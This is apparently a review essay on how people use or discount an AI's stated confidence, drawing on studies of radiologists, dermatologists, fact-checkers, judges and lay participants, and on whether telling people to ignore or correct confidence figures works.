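Over 50 trials, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Average sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to almost 3 with both of these AIs and with the standard AI. With the reversed AI, it fell from 0.59 to −1.2, an average that combines people who learned the reversal, who ended at −2.15, with those who didn't, who ended at 0.01.

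On average, the non-learners stopped using the AI's confidence figures rather than continuing to trust high ones. This is sensible for someone who can't work out what the figures mean. But people who had stopped paying attention would have produced the same result, so it is only weak evidence that the non-learners chose to ignore the AI's confidence.

### A correction or a cutoff?

Participants answered only "right" or "wrong" and never reported how likely they thought the AI was to be right. The model estimates their expectations from how often they answered "right" at each level of confidence. Someone who believed the AI was 70% accurate at a given level of confidence, and sensibly answered "right" every time, would appear to expect 100% accuracy.

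The participants may therefore have learned a cutoff instead of a correction. With the overconfident AI, answering "wrong" up to 70% and "right" from 80% would have been correct about 97% of the time. This rule works for accepting or rejecting a machine's answers. It is less useful to a radiologist who thinks a density is benign and has to decide how far a score of 80% should change her mind. She needs to know how often the AI is right when it reports 80%, so that she can weigh the score against her own evidence. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that their participants had no independent judgement to weigh.

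The AI's stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well. Its settings in the overconfident condition imply that, before rounding, answers stated at 70% confidence were right about 23% of the time and answers stated at 80% were right about 96% of the time. The AI was overconfident on average, stating about 69% confidence while being right half the time, but its highest figures were too low. Most participants would never have seen it make a mistake at 80% or above. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people can learn to give high figures less weight, which is the correction that users of an ordinary overconfident system need to make.

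That correction takes longer to learn. Suppose a system's answers at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time. A user who keeps a perfect tally needs about 21 such answers, with feedback on each, before the gap is twice the standard error of the observed accuracy. If the answers are right 80% of the time, the user needs 64. A software update could then make the tally outdated.

### When feedback is late or absent

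Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder without prompt feedback, which many professionals do not get. A radiologist sees a biopsy result only if someone orders a biopsy. If she dismisses a mark that was cancer, she may not find out until much later, or ever. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) adds that people often consult AI about things they don't know, which makes its errors hard to spot. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and they depend on much besides the advice. Some historical and political questions are never settled.

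Researchers tested the effect of feedback with university students, who answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

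In one experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation with an assistant. In the fifth conversation, an assistant that had been right all four times before changed students' answers 95% of the time, while one that had been wrong all four times still did so 61% of the time. In another experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

Students had been unsure of their answer to the fifth question, which made them easy to persuade. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment with 420 students. This time, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. They also assigned feedback at random. Among students who had conversations and received feedback, the assistant with the perfect record talked 67% out of their correct answer, and the assistant that had always been wrong talked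 21% out of it. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is strong evidence that people need feedback to learn how reliable an AI's answers are, at least over a few conversations. It is less direct evidence about stated confidence, because Jones and colleagues did not vary it. They also deliberately removed a clue that people can often use when nobody tells them who was right.

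In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) suggested that people judge an adviser by how often the two of them agree, and give more weight to cases where they feel sure of their own answer. If someone is 95% sure and the adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong, but disagreement is little evidence of error when the person is only 55% sure.

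Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people judge, over 500 trials, which of two boxes held more dots. Four virtual advisers with recorded voices gave advice, and each sounded sure half the time. Two were always right when they sounded sure, while the other two were no more likely to be right when they sounded sure than when they didn't. The calibrated advisers had more influence on participants, including the 23 who received no feedback after each trial.

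So people can learn something about an adviser's calibration unaided, but it is less clear whether they also learn to discount particular expressions of confidence. In the group with feedback, sounding sure increased an adviser's influence more when the adviser was calibrated. This pattern was not statistically significant in the group without feedback, but both groups were small and the difference between them was not reliable either. Participants without feedback may have adjusted their baseline trust in each adviser more than their response to "I'm sure".

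Judging an adviser by agreement also misleads people who make the same mistakes as the adviser, as may have happened in the income-prediction experiment. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that people will overrate an adviser who shares their biases. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, each student had answered two of the first four questions confidently and correctly and the other two confidently and wrongly, so their confidence didn't indicate whether the assistant was right. In ordinary use a person's confidence is usually a better guide, and people may learn more without feedback than these students did.

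When feedback comes late, people also have to work out which decision caused the outcome. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 people playing a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players made a series of decisions that affected the rest of the game. After poor results, they often changed decisions that had little to do with the failure, and tended to blame one of the advisers. The sample was too small to measure how common this is, but the difficulty would arise wherever several decisions contribute to one outcome.

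### Training people's own confidence

To use a machine's confidence well, people also need a realistic idea of how likely they are to be right themselves. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to improve people's self-assessment with training. In their final experiment, 117 people predicted incomes with help from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. About half first made 20 practice predictions. After each one, they learned the correct answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

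The training improved participants' calibration. When trained participants disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. They wrongly rejected the AI's advice less often, but how often they ended up wrong when the AI was wrong did not change significantly. Their final decisions were more accurate than those of untrained participants, partly because they had become better at the task itself. They were right 78% of the time even before seeing the AI's answers.

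Trained participants made more errors than untrained ones when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. This happened because the training had corrected only their confidence in themselves, and comparing that with the AI's confidence is a good strategy only if both are reliable. People who become more realistic about their own ability may therefore rely more on an AI's misleading confidence.

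Ma and colleagues told people directly how their confidence compared with their accuracy. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites earlier findings that people's calibration does not improve when they are told only which answers were right, and tests whether seeing an AI's probabilities works better. 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They made 100 judgements with feedback, practised with an AI's output visible after each judgement, and then took a test without the AI or feedback.

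All participants saw output from the same 94%-accurate AI, but in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only its answers. Only the group with the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The fitted averages imply that when these novices were 90% sure, they were right about 65% of the time before they saw the AI's output and about 77% afterwards.

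Accuracy rose by roughly three percentage points in all three groups. The people who saw the cautious figures therefore seem mainly to have learned to be less certain in general, rather than to recognise which cells were difficult. This resembles the drift in self-confidence that Li and colleagues found, except that here the machine's level of confidence happened to suit overconfident beginners. The result is evidence that people learn from a machine's confidence, but not that they learn to correct it.

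### Slow learning and lasting distrust

People can change their minds too slowly even with immediate feedback. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did ten cases of each task, saw the correct answer every time, and repeatedly estimated how likely the AI was to be right on the next case.

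In Biswas and colleagues' study, participants moved their beliefs about the AI in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule would require given how firmly they had held them. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and gives that belief as much weight as nine earlier observations. One error should lower the estimate to 72%, but at the rate observed in the study, it would fall only to about 76%. Li and Steyvers's participants could learn a useful rule even if they learned slowly, because they had a much clearer signal and 50 trials of a single task, compared with ten of each task in Biswas and colleagues' study.

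A run of confident mistakes can instead leave people too distrustful. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether a simulated AI had answered each of 60 questions correctly and bet up to 10 cents on each judgement. The questions had fictional premises, so participants had to rely on the AI's stated confidence. After each bet, they learned whether the AI was right. After the tenth question, some participants saw the AI give five wrong answers in a row with 70% to 100% confidence, then return to its earlier behaviour.

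These participants went on to bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that never saw the bad run. They also judged the AI's answers correctly less often, 78% of the time against 89%. Some caution was reasonable, because the AI's high confidence figures had been reliable until they suddenly became worthless, and nobody had told participants that the problem was over. But the caution persisted even after people had largely relearned which answers to accept. When Dhuliawala and colleagues compared bad runs of different lengths, people who had seen five confident errors were correct on 90% of the last 20 questions, close to the control group's 92%, but they still bet only 5.3 cents, against 6.8 cents.

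People also apply what they have learned to tasks where it may not hold. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants who finished one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, even though its accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia and mathematics questions and made the AI confidently wrong on only one type. Participants' bets on that type fell by 0.9 cents. Their bets on the other type also fell, by 0.5 cents, even though the AI's confidence there had been accurate throughout.

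## The view that experts already discount machines too much

If experts already give machines too little weight, a general instruction to disregard a machine's confidence could make their decisions worse, because they would reject even more good advice.

To test whether experts discount machines too much, an experimenter has to know how good the machine's advice is and how much of it the expert already knew. The largest study to measure both involved radiologists.

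### How 227 radiologists used an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. An academic program called CheXpert estimated the probability of various conditions from the X-ray alone. The radiologists saw its predictions for only some patients. Separately, they saw the clinical history of some patients, including doctors' notes and laboratory results.

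The radiologists gave their own probability for each condition and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. Their main results cover two broad categories of abnormality.

The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with a condition from those without it. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's own would have beaten 86% of them. Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. But it did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

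The average effect combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The AI's help improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI gave a condition a probability below 20%, and reduced it when the AI's prediction was in the uncertain middle range. The help also improved accuracy for radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and reduced it for those who would have been confident that a condition was absent.

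Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the losses, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, still does better than one who never saw the prediction. The radiologists must have made another mistake.

### Treating shared evidence as independent

To find that mistake, Agarwal and colleagues used 68 of the radiologists, who had read the same cases with and without the AI. They fitted versions of this model:

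log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log odds added by the AI + *d* × log odds from one's own reading

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1, provided the AI's term includes only information they didn't already get from their own reading. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87, and the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Agarwal and colleagues call the low weight on the AI (*b*) "automation neglect" and the false assumption of independence "signal dependence neglect".

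Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 40%. The AI, which has analysed the same image more accurately, puts it at 30%. If neither has any other information, she should move down to 30%. But if she treats the AI's prediction as separate evidence, she will take it as a further sign of disease, because 30% is above the usual 20%. She would then move up to 53% if she gave both judgements full weight, or to about 45% if she used the weights estimated for the radiologists. Her low weight on the AI makes the error smaller, but she still moves in the wrong direction.

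Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how this false assumption would affect them, then measured the AI's actual effect. Error here is the distance between a radiologist's probability and the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Effect of assuming independence | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
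| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

Weighted by their shares, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel, which explains why average accuracy did not change.

The weight of 0.26 may overstate how much the radiologists neglected the AI, because a source that overlaps with one's own evidence deserves less than full weight. In a version of the model that allowed for this overlap, *b* rose to 0.49 and *d* to 1.02. This version fitted the data less well, but it still implies that the radiologists gave the AI's new information only about half the weight it deserved. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis.

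The experiment only partly supports the idea that telling experts to disregard a machine would do harm. On average, these radiologists would have done no worse if they had ignored the AI. They would have lost its help on cases where it confidently predicted that nothing was wrong, but avoided the harm it did when its predictions were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its prediction.

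### Overconfidence in one's own evidence

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found a different cause of underreliance among members of the public. They asked 1,501 US adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw the probability that it was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o and recalibrated by the researchers. They could search the web, learned the right answer after every statement and earned more for accuracy.

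Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but they were right on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, participants would have done better by following it.

They also checked statements less carefully when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. Even so, they overruled the AI too often on these statements. Checking less carefully seems to have barely weakened their own evidence, except on statements the AI rated as probably false.

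People can underuse advice because they undervalue it or because they overvalue what they already think. The fact-checkers mostly overvalued their own judgment. Of the statements they marked as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting how much weight the fact-checkers gave the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

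The two errors can produce nearly the same answer. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false before anyone sees evidence. A person's own evidence alone gives it a 30% chance of being true, and independent evidence from an AI alone gives it a 75% chance. The table applies the weights from both studies.

| Who combines the evidence | Weight on the AI | Weight on own evidence | Chance that the statement is true |
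|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 1 | 1 | 56% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 38% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 39% |

The fact-checkers and the radiologists would both wrongly reject the AI's answer, and a warning about the AI would not help either group. The radiologists should give more weight to the AI's new information. The fact-checkers should be less sure of themselves, which was the aim of the training that Ma and colleagues tested.

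Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This explanation fits the numbers, but the studies also differed in task, AI system and method of estimating the weights. Nobody has yet compared these weights for experts and amateurs on the same task.

### Who should decide which cases

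Agarwal and colleagues used the first group's results to derive a policy for dividing the work between people and the AI. The AI decides alone when its probability is below 33% or above 69%. People decide the remaining cases and see the AI's exact probability. The researchers then tested this policy and several alternatives on 2,000 new participants.

| Policy | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
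| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see its probability | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

The last two results are statistically indistinguishable, so the benefit came from dividing the cases rather than from people and the AI working together on them.

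The first two rows are better evidence than the radiology study that ignoring an AI can do harm. When people had to decide everything, they did 3.4 percentage points worse if the AI's probability was hidden. People who perfectly obeyed an instruction to ignore it would presumably have done about as badly. But these probabilities were calibrated, and participants knew it, so the result does not show that people would do worse by ignoring figures that are badly wrong.

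Letting people overrule an AI lowers accuracy more when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the same participants would have done with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model that judged 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly when it could search the web. If people had the final say on every statement, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best policy would let people decide only 14% of statements and would reach 86.7%. These estimates assume that people would respond to a probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one.

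A designer might try to counter underreliance by exaggerating the AI's confidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this would raise accuracy from the 73.5% people achieved with honest figures to 74.7%, if they responded to the inflated figures the same way. Once people learned to correct for the exaggeration, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly lower than with honest figures, because the exaggerated ones contain less information.

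### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Specialists also rejected much of the good advice they received in a 2025 study by Küper, Lodde and colleagues, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The 223 dermatologists, who had an average of 15 years' experience, rated 24 images of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw a simulated AI's rating and could change their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but did not learn which of its ratings were right until the end.

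Küper and colleagues used two measures of reliance:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the dermatologist switched to the right answer: 139 of 1,384, or 10%.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the dermatologist kept the right answer: 487 of 569, or 86%.

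Going by the counts, the dermatologists' accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%. They would have reached 79% by always following the AI. More experienced dermatologists relied on it less, although they were no more accurate than their colleagues.

Someone who never looked at the AI would score 100% on self-reliance and 0% on AI reliance, so the dermatologists' 86% on self-reliance is not by itself evidence of good judgement about when to resist. They switched to the AI's answer in 10% of the cases where it would have corrected them, and abandoned a right answer in 14% of the cases where the AI was wrong. By this count, they were no more likely to accept good advice than bad. Küper and colleagues did find that the dermatologists moved their ratings slightly further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice.

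The 10% figure also understates the AI's influence, because it counts only the cases where the AI corrected a mistake. A rating of a malignant lesion was scored as correct only if it was above 60, and a rating of a benign one only if it was 40 or below. On average, dermatologists moved about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating. Someone who rated a malignant lesion at 30 and saw the AI's 80 would typically have moved to 35, which counts as no switch. To be scored as correct, they would have had to move about 60% of the way.

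### Do people resist an AI more when it is confident?

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) studied lie detection by showing 373 members of the public ten statements each about events such as operations and car accidents. Each statement came with the verdict of a fictitious AI lie detector, which participants believed was either 89% or 54% accurate. The AI and the participants rated each statement on the same scale, which in the analysis ran from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true).

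When the AI called a statement a lie, participants rated it on average 19 points closer to the truthful end than the AI did. When the AI called a statement true, they rated it on average 5 points closer to the lying end. The gaps grew as the AI became more confident, especially when it called a statement a lie. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people tend to assume honesty, dislike accusing others of lying and overrate their own ability to spot lies.

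However, a growing gap does not show that people were moving away from the AI. Participants gave no rating before they saw its verdict, so the experiment did not measure movement. Suppose someone would have rated a statement 60 without help, and always moves halfway towards the AI's rating. If the AI rates it 45, they answer 52.5, a gap of 7.5 points. If the AI rates it 5, they answer 32.5, a gap of 27.5 points. The more confident accusation moves them much further, and even changes their verdict, but leaves a much larger gap.

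The accuracy results are better evidence of underreliance. Participants with the more accurate AI had a 76% chance of rating a random true statement above a random lie, compared with 90% for the AI alone. With the less accurate AI, the figures were 57% and 54%, which are not reliably different.

Loconte and colleagues also assigned the AI's confidence at random, so it was unrelated to whether a verdict was right. Participants would have done best to follow the 89% accurate AI's verdicts and ignore its confidence. To discount the 54% accurate AI properly, they needed to keep their own ratings far from its most confident verdicts. They discounted this AI only slightly more than the accurate one. On verdicts of lying, their ratings were 22 points from the less accurate AI's, compared with 17 points for the accurate AI.

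### Is following advice the same as anchoring?

Researchers sometimes describe following wrong AI advice as anchoring. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that this label is often wrong. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. Any movement towards the wheel's number is an error because the number contains no information about the United Nations, whereas an AI's answer usually contains some information, so some movement towards it is correct.

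Collins criticises an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which people predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that made this seem true. In the main task, the AI was right only about 60% of the time. Its correct answers helped participants. When it was wrong, people who could see its answers did worse than people working alone, which Rastogi and colleagues attributed to anchoring. Collins replies that people could have avoided this only by ignoring an AI they had good reason to trust.

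The odds rule supports Collins here. Suppose a participant is 65% sure that a student will pass, and an AI they believe to be 85% accurate predicts failure. If the two judgements are independent, the participant should put the chance of failure at 75% and follow the AI. If the participant knew that the AI's real accuracy was 60%, they should put the chance of failure at 45% and keep their own answer. Participants who followed the AI therefore made an error, but a reasonable one given what they had been led to believe about its accuracy.

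This removes one piece of evidence for anchoring, but people may still anchor. Comparison with a benchmark can also show that people moved too much. When CheXpert predicted a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their own probabilities, whereas someone combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. This was clearly a mistake, though the cause may have been the false assumption of independence rather than anchoring.

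Collins also argues that people usually move too little towards AI advice. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues, who reviewed 106 studies and found that people and AI working together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This supports Collins only where the AI was the better of the two, because a shortfall where the person was better suggests that people relied on the AI too much. His claim is strongest for statistical prediction tasks, where the AI usually outperforms people.

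### Using the confidence but not the answer

People who underuse a machine's answers can still gain confidence from it. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer and precancerous changes in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that affects the lining of the gullet. They assessed half the videos first without an AI and then with it, and the other half in the reverse order.

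The endoscopists became more confident when the AI was added. When it was taken away, their confidence fell but their accuracy did not. Yet among the videos they first assessed alone, there were 240 cases in which their diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, and they switched to the right diagnosis in only 86 of them (36%).

The program highlighted suspicious areas and gave no percentages, so the endoscopists gained confidence from having its help, not from a stated figure. Roser and colleagues also report averages, so the same individuals may not have done both things. But the combination is easy to explain. A good program agrees with a competent doctor on most cases, and agreement can raise confidence without changing an answer, as Schultze and colleagues found with human advisers. When they disagree, the doctor may still keep her own view.

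Confidence that people absorb from a machine may even cause some of the underuse, as Li and colleagues suggested. Suppose a radiologist is 70% sure of her reading and a program gives the opposite answer with 75% confidence. If both are calibrated and independent, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the program's answer has a 56% chance of being right, and she should switch. But if months of working with the program have raised her self-confidence to 80% without making her more accurate, she would calculate that her own answer had a 57% chance of being right, and she would keep it. She takes the program's 75% at face value in both cases. Telling her to disregard it would give her another reason to keep the answer that is more likely to be wrong.

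## Whether telling people to disregard the confidence works

Telling the radiologist to disregard a program's 90% confidence can help or harm her judgement only if she can do it. An experimenter could test whether experts can by giving three groups of radiologists the same scans and the same AI answers. The first group would see no confidence percentages, the second would see them, and the third would see them and be told to ignore them. If the instruction worked, the third group would judge the scans the same way as the first.

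Searches turned up no experiment of this kind, though one may exist. In the nearest studies, either the participants are experts (judges) but the information doesn't come from a machine, or the information comes from an AI but the participants are members of the public. Most of these studies also gave people information about the advice and let them decide what to do with it, rather than giving them an order. The table separates four messages that a user might receive.

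| Message | What a user who accepts it should do | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| "Ignore the percentage" | Judge the case as if the percentage were absent | Judges who had to ignore inadmissible information |
| "The percentage is meaningless" | The same, but now with a reason | People who received numerical advice described as useless |
| "This AI is overconfident" | Lower each percentage by some amount | People who identified cities with an overconfident AI |
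| "AI systems can make mistakes" | Check the AI's answers more carefully | People who classified tissue samples with a biased AI |

A user who learns that the AI is overconfident knows to lower its confidence figures, but not by how much unless the message includes a number. From a general warning that the AI can make mistakes, the user can't tell whether to raise or lower the figures, or by how much. If the figures are calibrated, such a warning shouldn't change how anyone reads them, because a stated confidence of 90% already allows for one wrong answer in ten.

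### An order to ignore information

Judges regularly have to disregard something they have already heard. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested whether judges can do this by giving them short written cases. Only some of the judges learned a fact that the law did not allow them to use, so the difference between the two groups' decisions measures the influence of that fact.

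Inadmissible information influenced judges even when they had ruled it inadmissible or researchers had reminded them that it was. This was true of a demand one side made in a settlement conference, a conversation protected by attorney-client privilege, an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information the government had promised not to use at sentencing.

Judges did better in two other situations. They were able to set aside a confession that the police had obtained in violation of the defendant's right to counsel. And when they decided whether the police had had probable cause for a search, they were able to ignore what the search had found.

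The settlement demand is probably the closest parallel to an AI's percentage, since it is a number bearing directly on the amount the judge has to decide. The probable-cause cases suggest that an order to disregard information might work when the judge can decide from a separate set of facts, in this case what the police knew before the search. A radiologist has no such separation, because the program's score and her own reading both concern whether the same spot is cancer.

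It is also unclear whether the judges could not ignore the information or were not entirely willing to. Most of it was relevant, and a judge who has learned from a privileged conversation that a plaintiff is lying may be reluctant to decide the case as if the plaintiff were honest. A radiologist who believes a score contains some information might be similarly reluctant to ignore it. To test ability alone, an experimenter has to remove any reason to want to use the score.

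### Advice that people know to be useless

In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) ran four experiments to test whether people can ignore useless advice. They told participants that some of the advice was useless, but participants' final estimates still systematically moved towards it. The right weight for such advice is zero, so this design avoids the problem with the experiment Collins criticised, in which participants had good reason to trust the AI.

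Part of this movement could have been deliberate, since someone who believes a "useless" number might still contain some truth may choose to give it a little weight. Schultze and colleagues therefore controlled for how much participants intended to use the advice, and the effect remained. They attribute the unintended part to anchoring and found that it did not depend on the quality of the advice.

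If the unintended pull is the same for good and bad advice, people could give good advice too little weight and bad advice too much. Suppose the pull adds 0.1 to the weight a person intends to give. Someone who intends a weight of 0.3 for advice that deserves 0.5 ends up at 0.4, which is closer to the right weight but still too low. The pull does harm when someone intends to ignore worthless advice and ends up giving it a weight of 0.1. The experiments therefore don't conflict with the evidence that experts underuse good machines.

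In an earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (roughly, "the overuse of invalid advice"), Schultze (2010) told people that some of the numbers they saw were randomly generated by a computer and had no validity, but people still didn't discount those numbers completely. The data suggest two causes: people misjudged how valid the numbers were, and considering a number brought to mind knowledge that supported it. For example, a person who wonders whether a city could have 900,000 inhabitants may remember its airport and two universities but forget how quickly they once drove across it. These memories are accurate, so the person may not notice that the number influenced which ones came to mind.

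This second cause would make it hard to follow an instruction to ignore a figure. The radiologist can decide not to count the 90% as evidence, but by then she may have noticed the irregular edge that makes the spot look malignant and paid less attention to the features that make it look benign. She would have to search for those features deliberately to undo the effect.

Telling people that a number is arbitrary reduces its influence. In four experiments, Hütter and Fiedler (2019, *Advice taking under uncertainty*) presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. People gave the anchors less weight than the advice but were still influenced by them. Whether the number supposedly came from a person or a computer made no difference. Its influence depended on whether it concerned the specific item people were judging, as a score printed next to a suspicious spot does.

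Hütter and Fiedler also found that the weight people gave a number was related to their confidence only when they thought of the number as advice. So a figure that someone knows to be arbitrary may shift their estimate without making them surer of it. This is encouraging for people trying to discount an AI's stated confidence, since one of its main dangers is that it makes them surer than they should be.

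These experiments tested numbers offered as answers, while an AI's percentage is usually its confidence in an answer. A percentage can be both, as when a radiologist estimates the probability of malignancy and a program shows her its own estimate. If she estimates 40%, the program shows 90%, and she unintentionally gives the program's number a weight of 0.1, her estimate would rise to 45%. That shift would rarely change a yes-or-no diagnosis, but it could matter when she is close to the threshold for ordering a biopsy, and it would matter more if it pushed thousands of readings in the same direction.

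### Telling people which way the machine errs

A designer who knows that a system is overconfident can tell users, so that they can correct its confidence instead of ignoring it. The most direct test is a pair of experiments in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Participants looked at photographs and decided whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After their first answer, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own. People working alone were right on about 65% of these photographs.

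Each experiment had 126 participants in three groups of 42. The AI was right on 70% of photographs for every group, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Participants worked through 10 photographs with the AI, answered questions about it, and then worked through another 30 without feedback.

In the first experiment, participants received no help in judging the AI. After the first 10 photographs, only 11 of the 42 who used the overconfident AI (26%) recognised it as overconfident. Most participants with a badly calibrated AI thought its confidence was about right.

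In the second experiment, participants first read a statement that the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They had to stay on the page for at least 10 seconds and tick a box to confirm that they understood. After each of the first 10 photographs, they learned whether their answer was right, and at the end they learned how accurate they and the AI had been. With this information, 31 of the 42 participants with the overconfident AI (74%) correctly described it as overconfident. The other 11 gave a different answer, a few minutes after confirming that they understood the statement.

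The table shows how participants then used the AI on the remaining 30 photographs.

| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, without support | Advice adopted, with support | Gain in accuracy, without support | Gain in accuracy, with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

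Support clearly changed how people used the overconfident AI. Their rate of adopting wrong advice (misuse) fell by about 10 percentage points, but their rate of rejecting correct advice (disuse) rose by about 7. These changes largely cancelled out, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed.

The calibrated AI's answers were just as accurate as the overconfident AI's, and its confidence was 10 points lower on average. A participant who took about 10 points off each of the overconfident AI's figures would therefore have been in much the same position as someone with the calibrated AI. People with the calibrated AI adopted 59% of its advice. Participants with the overconfident AI adopted 70% without support and 46% with it, so they could evidently discount its confidence, but they went from trusting it too much to trusting it too little.

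The statement itself may have contributed to this. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, which is twice the real one. Someone who took 20 points off a stated 80% would get 60%, below the 65% accuracy of a typical participant working alone, and would have reason to keep their own answer in a disagreement. With the correct adjustment, to 70%, the AI's answer would usually be the better choice.

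Participants with the underconfident AI read that it was more accurate than its confidence suggested, with an example in which it claimed 70% and was right 90% of the time. They should have followed it more often, but the increase from 40% to 45% was not statistically significant. Their trust in its predictions fell by about two thirds of a standard deviation, compared with about one standard deviation for the overconfident AI. Users seem to have taken either statement mainly as a sign that the AI was faulty, and to have become warier of its answers as well as its confidence. Li and colleagues suggest that people apply social standards to machines, and see an overconfident one as arrogant and an underconfident one as lacking in skill.

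The support combined a statement with feedback, so the experiments can't show with certainty which of them mattered. Some details suggest it was the statement. Ten photographs are far too few to reveal a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so the participants who recognised the overconfidence must have relied largely on what they had read. Participants with the calibrated AI received the same kind of feedback on an AI that was wrong just as often, and their trust did not fall significantly. But they had also read a reassuring statement, which may have offset the effect of seeing the AI fail.

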